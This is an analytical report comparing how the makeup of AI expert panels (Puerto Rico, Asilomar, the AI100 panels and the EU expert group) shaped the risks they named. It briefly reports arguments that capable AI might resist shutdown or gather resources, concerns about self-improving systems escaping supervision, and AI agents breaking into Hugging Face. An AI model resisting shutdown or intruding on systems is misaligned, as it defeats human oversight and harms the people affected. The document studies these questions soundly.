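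The long-term part applies the same four headings to far more capable systems. A system that selects the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. It may also gather resources, since these help with almost any goal. Russell and colleagues therefore propose research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or changes to their goals, and on ways to contain systems that people cannot yet trust. They argue that few researchers would confidently call the probability of such systems negligible, and that a small probability justifies a modest investment, as it does with fire insurance. They do not say that such systems are likely.

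Russell and colleagues present the agenda as a continuation of the AAAI panel's work. They quote the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its requests for more research, but leave out its advice to reassure the public. They also reject critics' description of the agenda as "anti-AI".

The paper was written by a computer scientist, a Future of Humanity Institute researcher and a physicist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. János Kramár and Richard Mallah, who gave major input to the first draft, also belonged to the Future of Life Institute. The drafting group was therefore much closer to the AI safety community than the conference as a whole, although economists, lawyers and former AAAI panellists commented on the text.

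The agenda's references closely match the guest list. The economics part cites Brynjolfsson, McAfee and two other attendees, Michael Osborne and James Manyika. The legal part cites Vladeck, Calo and Heather Roff, an attendee who studied the ethics of autonomous weapons. The long-term part cites Bostrom's book and at least six technical reports from MIRI. The agenda has no entry on discrimination by deployed systems, and it mentions race and gender only in a remark about who might lose most from automation. It looks as though the attendees brought their own concerns to the agenda. However, the organisers may also have invited them because they already knew and valued their work, in which case the choice of guests partly settled the agenda.

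Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, on 15 January, Musk announced a donation of 10 million dollars for research grants, which the Future of Life Institute would administer, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Asilomar conference in 2017 opened with a two-day workshop for the institute's grant winners. The programme names 25 of them as speakers, 11 of whom had been on the Puerto Rico list.

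### Who came to Asilomar in 2017

Conn names 156 people in the caption to the group photograph and an attached list of those missing from the photograph. The count is slightly low because it omits DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who spoke at Asilomar. At least 45 of the 156 had biographies in the Puerto Rico list. At least six had served on the AAAI panel, including four of the five panel members who had come in 2015, plus Andrew Ng and Manuela Veloso.

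The main conference programme lists 51 speakers and panellists. Sixteen were affiliated with companies, eight of them with Google or DeepMind. Two more came from OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Only four worked for a government, the United Nations or a rights group: Jason Matheny, who ran an American intelligence research agency; Irakli Beridze of a UN crime and justice institute; Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union; and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch.

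These four nevertheless filled a gap in the 2015 roster. The sociologist Craig Calhoun helped fill it too, as did Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who studied the social effects of AI and founded the AI Now Institute later in 2017. Crawford sat on the panel about AI and law, but Calhoun and Whittaker do not appear on the main programme.

The attendees were mostly American and European. According to Slate Star Codex, participants discussed how competition to build superintelligence might lead developers to skip safety tests, then realised that they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

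### Twenty-three principles and a 90 per cent rule

The main output in 2017 was a set of principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the organisers produced them:

1. They collected views from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a draft list.
2. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily.
3. Small groups discussed the principles at Asilomar, adding some and writing competing versions of others.
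4. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those with at least 90 per cent support.

Under the threshold, 16 people could have blocked a principle if all 156 on the list had voted. AI safety organisations had more than 16 people there, so their members could have blocked any text they disliked. Crawford, Whittaker, Calhoun, Romero and Goose were too few to do so, even by voting together. Any small group also had to persuade nearly everyone else to get a demand adopted, which favoured general wording. The institute's account does not list the rejected proposals, so it is impossible to say which risks the vote removed.

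The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its 23 principles into three groups. The first five concern research, including its funding and how rival developers can avoid cutting corners on safety. The next 13, under "Ethics and Values", contain most of the text on present harms. Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and under principle 8, any use of AI in judicial decisions should come with a satisfactory explanation. Principles 12 and 13 concern personal data and liberty, 14 and 15 the sharing of benefits, and 18 an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

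The last five principles concern long-term risk. They warn against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI and call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, as well as strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. They also say that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Principle 10, in the middle group, is also relevant to long-term risk because it asks that highly autonomous systems pursue goals that align with human values.

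The principles on long-term risk are a large change from the AAAI panel's reassurance. At least 90 per cent of a group that included many leading AI researchers agreed that existential danger needed planning. But they agreed only that planning should be proportionate to the expected impact, which a person who thinks that impact is tiny can also accept. According to Slate Star Codex, the conference did a great job of making everyone believe that everyone valued safety research, whether or not they all did.

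The Asilomar principles do not name some present harms that participants discussed at the conference. Slate Star Codex lists biased algorithms among the conference topics, but no principle mentions bias or discrimination. Most of the economists there seemed convinced that technological unemployment was real and already happening. The principles never use the word "unemployment", and the closest they come is a research question about maintaining people's "resources and purpose" as automation spreads. Economists attended and had their own session, so the choice of participants alone does not explain this omission. The vote, or the search for wording that everyone could accept, probably matters more.

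### Whose concerns dominated

In an interview that the institute published, Weld agreed with the principle about not assuming upper limits on AI capabilities, but objected that it implied superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried far more about job losses, and about terrorists programming an AI system to kill people, than about a system deciding to do so on its own. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended the principle by comparing it with cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case and lose little if they are wrong. Weld answered, in effect, that worst-case thinking uses up limited attention.

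Hibbard, who attended the Puerto Rico conference but is not on the Asilomar list, thought the Asilomar principles on transparency were far too narrow. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he noted that they cover only the causes of harm and judicial decisions, while many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice.

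Blue and Hogan later made the broadest criticism in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), arguing that the Asilomar process promoted longtermism, shut out the public and strengthened industry's control over the rules for AI. They point out that a follow-up meeting in 2000, attended by many organisers of the 1975 conference, had already judged that conference's model out of date because opinion on biotechnology had polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to regulate themselves. Berg himself warned in 2008 that it would be too late for that kind of self-regulation once corporate scientists dominated a field. The criticism of industry's role is strong, because 16 of the 51 people on the 2017 programme were affiliated to companies.

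Other parts of Blue and Hogan's account are weaker. They say that over 1,000 people took part and that Whittaker was absent, but the participant list has 156 names, including Whittaker's. They say the conference focused on existential risk and doomsday speculation, but its sessions also covered economics, law and policy, and only the last five principles belong to the long-term group. Most of their best evidence that present harms were already well documented came after the meeting, with six of the eight works they cite on this point published in 2017 or later. Their criticism about participation is better supported. The public could read and sign the principles but had no part in setting the agenda, and groups harmed by existing systems had hardly any representatives.

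The organisers had responded to similar complaints in 2017. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, told Gizmodo that they hoped to involve a very diverse set of stakeholders but also wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of developers who understood the systems. He defended the vagueness of the call for "beneficial intelligence", saying the aim was to make developers think about consequences at all. Conn (2017), in *Joshua Greene Interview*, called the principles "a start" and said the institute had begun a series of interviews about them because of the criticism.

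Aguirre's case for relying on developers is reasonable for questions about what AI systems can do or how they might fail, but much less convincing for questions about which outcomes count as harm, because knowing how a system works gives nobody special authority on that. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values are. Lin thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with the question, and warned that an AI system that faithfully followed the wrong values could be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

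## The One Hundred Year Study panels of 2016 and 2021

Patrick Lin, the philosopher who had criticised the Asilomar discussions, later joined the committee that oversees the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The study, based at Stanford University, appoints a new expert panel about every five years. Its 2016 and 2021 panels come closest to a before-and-after test of how membership affects the risks a panel names. Both had 17 members and worked for the same institution, but the organisers deliberately changed the mix of fields for the second.

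### Origins and organisation

According to AI100, Eric Horvitz proposed the study after convening the 2009 AAAI panel, whose questions had proved too large for a single study. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014, and the project began that December, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the 2009 panel as largely a reflection within the field. Horvitz wanted the new study to look beyond the field as well, to other disciplines and society.

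A standing committee runs the study. It frames the questions, picks a chair and recruits the panel that writes the report. It also comments on drafts, and the 2021 panel thanked committee members for suggestions on everything "from tone to detailed word choices". Several early committee members had sat on the 2009 panel, including Horvitz, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth. Grosz was the committee's first chair, and Horvitz stayed until 2019.

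### A hurried first panel

The committee expected to have several years to find a topic and bring in social scientists and humanities scholars, but within months it shortened the schedule because public interest in AI had grown so fast. It recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, as chair, and he helped choose the other members.

Grosz and Stone say they wanted a panel varied in specialty, region, gender and career stage. They concede that haste left it "less geographically and field diverse than ideal", as some readers had pointed out. Grosz had chaired the committee and Stone the panel, so they had reason to defend the roster, which makes the admission more credible. Haste probably also favoured people the organisers already knew. Five of the 17 (Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe) had served on the 2009 panel.

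The short schedule also narrowed the panel's assignment. The committee asked how AI might affect daily life in North American cities over the next 15 years, and what design, ethical and policy challenges would follow. It chose North America because the panel had no time to study the great variety of cities elsewhere. The focus on city life also excluded military uses of AI from the panel's scope.

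The panel chose its topics in online meetings, drafted much of the text in one day in February 2016 and agreed on its main messages that July. The report came out in September.

### The two rosters

The table counts fields in the same way as the one for Puerto Rico.

| Field | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, AI and robotics | 13 | 8 |
| Law | 1 | 2 |
| Political science and public policy | 1 | 2 |
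| Sociology and the social study of technology | 0 | 2 |
| Economics | 1 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 1 |
| Psychology | 0 | 1 |
| Natural sciences | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **17** |

Technical researchers fell from 76 per cent of the panel in 2016 to 47 per cent in 2021. The main non-technical members in 2016 were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the lawyer Ryan Calo and AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied regional economies and led the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. William Press, classed here as a natural scientist, had trained in physics and also held a post in computer science. Counting him as a computer scientist would raise the 2016 share to 82 per cent.

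The 2021 panel included the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ifeoma Ajunwa, who studied the law of automated hiring and workplace surveillance. Some of these members could go under more than one heading. Ajunwa and Karen Levy had both trained in law and sociology, and Gillian Hadfield worked on law and economics. Putting them under a different heading would not change the number of technical members.

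Both panels had 13 members from universities and three from companies. The companies were Rethink Robotics, Microsoft and Alphabet's research division X in 2016, and LinkedIn, Google and Sony in 2021. The seventeenth member in 2016 was Etzioni, who ran a non-profit AI research institute, and in 2021 it was Terah Lyons, who had led the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with outside groups.

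The panels' geography changed only a little. Fifteen members of the first panel worked in the United States or Canada, as did 13 of the second. The other four members in 2021 worked in Britain, Japan and Australia. The 2016 panel had one member from a developing country, Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The 2021 panel had none, although its charge covered the whole world.

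Julie Shah, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the only person on both panels. A comparison of the two reports therefore cannot show whether individuals changed their minds, unlike Selman's account of the years after 2009.

### Widening the second panel

Before the organisers chose the second panel, the standing committee expanded its own membership to include more expertise in ethics and social science, according to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). By 2021 its 13 members included Lin, Brynjolfsson, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the sociologist Judy Wajcman.

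The enlarged committee then invited proposals for preparatory workshops. It received more than 100 from around the world and funded two, both held in 2019. "Prediction in Practice" was about using AI to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, where the data miss the social circumstances that shape decisions. "Coding Caring" covered the use of AI in caring for people, including the role of gender and labour relations.

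The committee drew on the workshops when it wrote the new charge, "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life". It set 12 standing questions that later panels could answer again, and added two from the workshops. One of the standing questions was about the most pressing dangers of AI. The committee recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, as chair. Two of the workshop organisers, Levy and Morgan Currie, also joined the panel. The panel started work in the autumn of 2020 and never met in person because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

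Littman told Brown University (2021) that people working in a wide variety of areas were now "rightly considered AI experts". Stone, who had become chair of the standing committee, still called the reports the work of "AI insiders". But Stone used the term for people who create AI algorithms or who study AI's influence on society as their main job, which could now include sociologists and lawyers.

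### The risks compared

The two panels differed least on jobs. The 2016 panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. It also expected new kinds of work, but noted that these are harder to imagine than the jobs likely to disappear. It wanted society to start dealing with the consequences immediately. The 2021 panel judged that AI's economic effects had so far been smaller than optimists and pessimists had expected. Each panel included an economist.

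The 2021 panel gave bias much more attention than the 2016 panel had. The first panel discussed it mainly under policing, warning that predictive tools might unfairly target innocent people but adding that well-designed tools could reduce human bias. The second panel was much less hopeful. In its answer on pressing dangers, it warned against treating statistical predictions as certainties in criminal justice and medicine, and described policing software that predicted more crime in areas with many non-white and low-income residents. It also cited a recruiting tool that Amazon had scrapped because it was biased against women. From these cases, the panel concluded that automated decisions often reproduce or magnify the prejudice they are supposed to remove.

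The 2016 report contained little about disinformation, and Grosz and Stone did not include it among the main messages they picked out two years later. The 2021 panel named it as one of the main dangers and called it a threat to democracy. GeekWire, a technology news site, listed faked images and videos, bots that manipulate public opinion, and intrusions on privacy among the risks in the 2021 report.

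The two panels also differed in how much they expected from technology. The 2016 panel called early efforts to use AI in poor communities promising and asked for targeted incentives and funding. The 2021 panel named "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI is a cure for social problems rather than a tool, as one of the most pressing dangers. One of its examples was automated welfare administration, which can become rigid and shut out migrants and other people who do not fit its categories.

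The 2016 panel, by contrast, feared that misunderstandings about AI could fuel opposition to useful technologies, and said poorly informed regulation that stifled innovation would be "a tragic mistake". The 2009 panel had similar worries about public anxiety. But the 2016 panel also said society was spending too little on research into AI's social effects, and recommended that AI systems be open enough for academics, government experts and journalists to test them for fairness and safety.

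The change in perspective is especially clear in care work. In 2016 the panel considered robots that help in the home and AI that supports doctors, and it described the obstacles as expensive hardware, poor data sharing, regulation and the need to win the trust of doctors, nurses and patients. One question in the 2021 report was entirely about AI in physical and emotional care, and the workshop behind it had covered who does this work and on what terms.

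The second panel discussed military AI, but only as a case study. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) places lethal autonomous weapons under the question of how governments should act. Two panellists, Michael Horowitz and Toby Walsh, had worked on the subject for years. Horowitz, a political scientist, studied military technology, and Walsh, a computer scientist, had campaigned for a ban on such weapons.

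The panels' treatment of existential risk changed less than their treatment of any other topic except jobs. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own or was likely to do so soon. The 2021 panel did not repeat this reassurance. It began its answer on pressing dangers by acknowledging that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes more worrying as they grow more capable. It mentioned research on systems that depend less on precisely stated objectives, which are easy to get wrong, and it noted the danger of machines that can spy and kill on a large scale. The rest of the answer covers what the panel called subtler dangers at present.

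The 2021 panel described loss of control as a growing concern in one answer, but in another it treated fear of powerful AI mostly as something the public was outgrowing. In that second answer, AI100's *SQ6. How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, the panel welcomed signs that people were moving beyond "Terminator and robot overlord fears" and thinking about social and economic effects.

### Did the new members make the difference?

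Hadfield saw a large contrast between the reports. In comments published by the AI news outlet ActuIA, Hadfield said the first report had concentrated on technical progress and "only briefly addressed risks and challenges". Grosz and Stone's summary supports this, since most of its messages about applications concern benefits and how to achieve them. But three things changed between the reports.

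The change in the committee's questions alone would have produced a longer list of dangers. The committee asked the first panel about the future of North American cities and the challenges AI would raise there, and asked the second what the most pressing dangers of AI were. According to Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence*, the committee wrote the questions before it assembled the second panel. The panellists therefore did not choose to include the chapters on dangers and on care.

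Events between the two panels also help explain why their reports differ. The word "deepfake" came into use in 2017, so the first panel could not have discussed it. Amazon's recruiting tool and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of millions of Facebook users' data both became widely known in 2018. Littman favoured this kind of explanation in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), saying the report reflected a public conversation that had moved from excitement to concern.

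However, events explain some of the additions much better than others. Critics of technology had been writing about "solutionism" since at least 2013, and sociologists had studied the low pay and status of care work for decades. A panelist who knew that literature could have raised either subject in 2016, but the first panel had no sociologist or philosopher. The change in membership therefore explains these two additions better than events do.

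Bias is an intermediate case. In May 2016, while the first panel was still revising its text, the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. The panel did mention unfair targeting in policing, so its technical members knew about the problem, but it gave bias less space than the 2021 panel did and was more optimistic about solving it.

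New members probably affected the second report, but much of their influence came before the panel existed. Ethicists and social scientists joined the standing committee, which chose workshops on prediction and care, and those workshops supplied questions and two panellists. A new panel answering the 2016 charge would probably have produced a report closer to the first one. If 13 technical researchers had answered the 2021 questions, they would have had to write about care and prediction, although they might have treated these as engineering problems.

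The record only partly fits another possible explanation, that the standing committee had already reached its view and chose people who would express it. Grosz and Stone had written that they wanted a wider range of fields, but they had not published a set of conclusions about risk. The 2021 panel also thanked Stone for finding clever ways to settle the members' "not-uncommon differences of opinion", which suggests that the committee had not simply picked people who agreed with one another.

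### What the wider panel still left out

AI100 defines an expert as someone who builds AI or studies its effects for a living. This includes a sociologist like Levy, who wrote about the electronic surveillance of truck drivers, but not the drivers themselves. No member of either panel worked for a government, a trade union or a civil rights group. Two organisers of the 2019 workshops, Miranda Bogen and David G. Robinson, came closer because they belonged to Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice.

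Neither panel had a member from an organisation devoted to AI safety, although such organisations had been prominent in Puerto Rico in 2015. Hadfield, who had written about aligning AI with human interests and advised OpenAI on policy, was the closest to that community. Two members of the 2016 panel were well-known sceptics about the danger. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had argued in 2014 that AI was a tool and not a threat. Soon after the report, Etzioni published an article disputing that experts saw superintelligence as a threat.

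Grosz and Stone explain that the first panel also deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment by people at the heart of the field. But the panel itself decided what counted as excessive, and it had no safety researcher among its members to defend the views it judged that way.

The 2016 verdict is easy to defend given the state of AI at the time. It concerned only imminent danger, and the most capable systems of that year did one thing well, such as playing the board game Go. The 2021 panel's position is harder to defend. In 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks without special training for each, and the panel discussed the technique behind such models in its answer on more general AI. Yet it gave the risks of general systems only a few lines. It also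 left cyberattacks out of its principal dangers, though they were among the 2009 panel's most specific warnings.

### The third panel, November 2026

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. The panel was smaller, with 12 members, and Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, chaired it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Walsh served again, and other members included the computer scientists Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, also lists two specialists in language technology, Lucie Flek and Iryna Gurevych, and Iyad Rahwan, who studies how people and machines behave together. Even without Rahwan, computer scientists held at least half the seats, about the same proportion as in 2021 or more.

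The organisers also tried a new way to fill a seat on the next panel. In 2023 they offered it as the prize in an essay competition that invited comments on the first two reports. Moody College of Communication's *UT Austin assistant professor appointed to expert panel on artificial intelligence* names the winner as Samantha Shorey, a communication scholar. The Daily Texan's *UT professor to join Stanford panel on AI research* (2023) describes her as a design researcher too. A competition can reach people the committee has never met, but only if they know about the study and can write about it.

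Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's 12 main findings. One is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. In 2018 Grosz and Stone had used the phrase "science fiction" for general-purpose AI itself. The panel named cybersecurity as a major area of risk, because people may abuse AI and because powerful systems might cause harm themselves. The report came out four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Military AI, which the 2016 charge excluded and the 2021 panel treated as a case study, was now a "transformative force in active conflicts". The panel also found that the public had had little say in how companies and governments develop and use AI.

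This third report allows a cleaner comparison than the first two because the 2026 panel answered the same 12 standing questions as its predecessor. Its charge can therefore explain little of the new emphasis on risks that had once seemed fanciful. The panel's membership probably doesn't explain it either, since the known members are mostly computer scientists, the group that had been least worried in 2009 and 2016. Advances in AI are a better explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, suggests that these advances surprised the experts. One of the talk's topics was why insiders in the field had underestimated how far developers could get by making the same kind of model larger.

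## The European Commission's expert group on AI, 2018–2019

In March 2018 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the panels at Asilomar and Stanford, which had advised their own field or the public, this group would advise an institution that proposes laws. The group published a draft of its first document, a set of ethics guidelines, in December 2018 and the final text four months later. Several members told journalists how two kinds of warning had been softened or removed.

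### How 52 people came to write the guidelines

According to the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the group would have up to 30 members. Some would serve as individuals, some would represent an interest shared by several organisations, and others would represent a single organisation, such as a company or a trade union. Applicants needed good English and experience of AI or a relevant subject, such as law, ethics or labour economics. People applying as individuals also had to declare any conflict of interest. The Commission promised a "balanced representation of relevant know-how and areas of interest" but set no quota for any kind of member.

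In June 2018, after receiving nearly 500 applications, the European Commission appointed 52 people to its expert group on AI (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The group was to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. The guidelines would cover fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy and fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Neither document would bind the Commission.

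The group was to decide by consensus. If it had to vote, a simple majority would decide, and members on the losing side could attach their reasons to the text.

Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, chaired the group. According to slides that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, showed at the European Parliament in March 2019, Nozha Boujemaa, a research director at the French computing institute Inria, led the working group on the guidelines, and the computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan led the one on policy.

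The call had asked for a first draft by the summer of 2018, but the group did not meet until 27 June. It published the draft on 18 December and took comments until 1 February. It received more than 500, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The group then had about two months to read them, settle its disagreements and finish the text, which it presented on 8 April 2019.

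In February, Christiane Woopen wrote to the Commission's president of "serious concerns" about the early work on AI ethics. She chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a standing committee that advises the Commission and whose earlier work the new group was supposed to use. Research Professional News' *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019) quotes her fear that the approach treated technological mastery as "an end in itself".

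### Counting the seats

The table covers the 52 names on the Commission's list of July 2018, which the blog post *europa.eu AI* (2018) reproduces with job titles. Ala-Pietilä counts as a company member because of his board seats.

| Employer type | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 18 |
| Companies | 16 |
| Industry associations | 4 |
| Civil society | 5 |
| Public bodies | 4 |
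| Independent, or no employer given | 5 |
| **Total** | **52** |

On this count, business held 20 seats. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 with lobbying associations. They counted ten seats for organisations that defend consumers or civil rights, and four for specialists in ethics. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decisions, published their article in English. It had an interest in the subject because it had held a seat itself until October 2018.

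Most of the gap comes from the five members who are hard to classify. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is listed as a founding engineer of Skype, and two specialists in AI and data are listed without an employer. Adding these three to the 20 gives 23, which is also the number for companies in Metzinger's slides. If the 23 already includes the industry associations, the figure of 26 counts some of them twice. A few members had also left by April 2019, so the two counts do not cover exactly the same people.

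The figure of ten for consumer and civil rights organisations is too high. Breton (2022), answering a European Parliament question as the commissioner responsible, divided the final membership of 50 into 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. The figure of ten evidently combines the last two categories. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, wrongly wrote in *Laying down the law on AI* that business representatives formed a majority. The highest count of business representatives is exactly half the group.

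The count of "four ethicists" depends on a strict definition. Eight members, including a roboticist and two law professors, had "ethics" or "philosophy" in their job descriptions. The four whose main work was philosophy were Metzinger, Luciano Floridi, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Mark Coeckelbergh, who later joined a United Nations panel on AI. Tallinn was the only member with a clear link to the AI safety community. He and Francesca Rossi of IBM had attended the Future of Life Institute's conferences.

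Unlike either AI100 panel, the group included a trade unionist, a consumer advocate and campaigners for digital rights. Thiébaut Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver (*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, 2022) that the confederation got its seat only when a smaller union withdrew. The call for applications listed the selection criteria, although Weber complained that nobody knew them. It did not explain how the Commission would weigh a bank's application against a union's.

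Breton defended the mix by saying that the group had to write about investment as well as ethics. This required knowledge of research, business, data protection and law, he said, and the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. That is a fair reason for including many companies in work on the investment recommendations, but a weaker one for giving them so many seats in a group that also wrote the ethics guidelines. The Commission could have appointed two groups. EUobserver also reported, citing internal documents, that an earlier plan had more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The growth from 30 seats to 52 therefore seems to have favoured business.

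### The red lines

The group asked Metzinger, who taught at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. According to Klöver and Fanta, the two ran several workshops and proposed limits on research into autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are machines.

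All four subjects appear in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". The group noted that its members had not agreed on how worrying the four were, and that it might later shorten the list. It also balanced most of the warnings with exceptions or benefits. It said that face recognition raised strong concerns, but that identifying people could be desirable in cases of fraud or terrorist financing. It also said that autonomous weapons could start an uncontrollable arms race, but might reduce collateral damage.

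An absolute rule survived elsewhere in the draft. In a passage on citizens' rights, the group wrote that people "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". A few pages later, it treated scoring as a question of whether it was proportionate and what it was for, with a chance to opt out where possible. The two passages read as if different people had drafted them.

The final guidelines contain neither the term "red lines" nor the term "non-negotiable". Klöver and Fanta report that the text instead refers to concerns and tensions, which developers should weigh and document. One of Metzinger's slides reads, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." The next line on the slide is a small concession that in some situations no trade-off is ethically acceptable.

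Two members blamed industry. Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä had asked him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that company representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, was the person who got "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not respond to EUobserver's requests.

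Both witnesses had lost the argument, and no minutes or record of a vote have surfaced to confirm their account. It is still credible, since they gave it independently of any formal process, they agree on the main point, and the wording did change in the way they describe. Industry did not win every dispute. Weber and others refused when Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the text.

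Companies did not need a majority of seats to get their way on this point. In a group that works by consensus, a credible threat to leave can be enough, because the convenor wants every constituency to endorse the result. The 90 per cent rule at Asilomar in 2017 had a similar effect, though through a vote. Bergmann worked for a company and was one of the two people drafting the prohibitions, which is a reason not to read too much into employer type.

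### The long-term risks

The draft's last "critical concern" was about systems that did not yet exist. It had its own warning that the subject had been "highly controversial" among members. The group named three possibilities:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning systems that have experiences of their own. A footnote warned that this could create large amounts of suffering.
- Artificial moral agents, which would reach moral judgements and act on them without people. They could make it harder to hold anyone responsible.
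- General AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. Even if its designers had carefully built in human values, nothing would guarantee that its successors kept them.

The third is close to the intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009, combined with loss of control. The group called all three speculative, placed them in the very distant future and said that their probability might be very low. Because the harm could be very high, it recommended keeping them in view and funding research to reduce the uncertainty, but it did not propose to ban or delay anything.

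The final guidelines mention the three examples only in a footnote, according to which some members took them seriously as long-term concerns while many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, two of the group's best-known members on AI ethics, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Dignum worked on the social and ethical side of AI at Delft University of Technology, and Floridi was a professor of philosophy at Oxford.

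Academics were using the same tactic that Metzinger attributed to the companies. Journalists who had interviewed Metzinger and other members reported the threat, but they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi.

A month later, Floridi defended the guidelines in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He wrote that they were consistent with the current state of the debate on AI ethics, and did not mention the dispute. The dangers he discussed were that people might misuse, overuse or underuse AI, and that organisations might test systems on the public. These priorities fit with leaving out conscious machines, but they do not explain why he would have resigned over a few paragraphs. Dignum does not appear to have published an account of the episode.

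AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that calculations about remote catastrophes only look rigorous, because they hide how little anyone knows about the future, and that large hypothetical numbers draw attention away from present harms that are harder to quantify. This objection would apply to the deleted section of the draft, which reasoned that a tiny probability matters when the harm is huge. An ethicist might also have feared that discussing conscious machines would make a document about face recognition and hiring software look frivolous. Dignum and Floridi could have made these arguments, but it would be wrong to present them as theirs.

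Metzinger agreed that the scenarios were very unlikely, but thought that was no reason to ignore them. The group could have accommodated both his view and AlgorithmWatch's by keeping the section and cutting its claims about probability, since the recommendation was only for more research. If Klöver and Fanta describe the threat to withdraw correctly, it ruled out that compromise.

### What a count of fields would have missed

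Counting the philosophers would not have predicted this outcome. Metzinger and Floridi were both university philosophers, so they have the same field and employer labels, but they took opposite sides. Dignum's label is less certain, because Klöver and Fanta call her an ethicist and the Commission's list describes her as an associate professor of "Social Artificial Intelligence". Either label would group her with people who disagreed with her. Doubling the number of ethicists might have strengthened the red lines, but it could have shifted the group's position on long-term risk in either direction.

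The members' earlier work helps explain what the draft covered. Metzinger had long studied consciousness, and artificial consciousness came first in the list of examples. Floridi was the lead author of the 2018 paper from which the draft took its five ethical principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair, and make systems explicable. His co-authors included Dignum, Rossi and the roboticist Raja Chatila, all members of the group. Floridi and his colleagues had compared six earlier sets of principles, including the Asilomar ones, and condensed them into general rules based on medical ethics. The five principles do not include Asilomar's specific warnings about superintelligence and catastrophic risk.

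Floridi and Dignum therefore had more influence than two members out of 52 normally would. The group had based the first chapter of its guidelines on their work, and losing them would have embarrassed the group.

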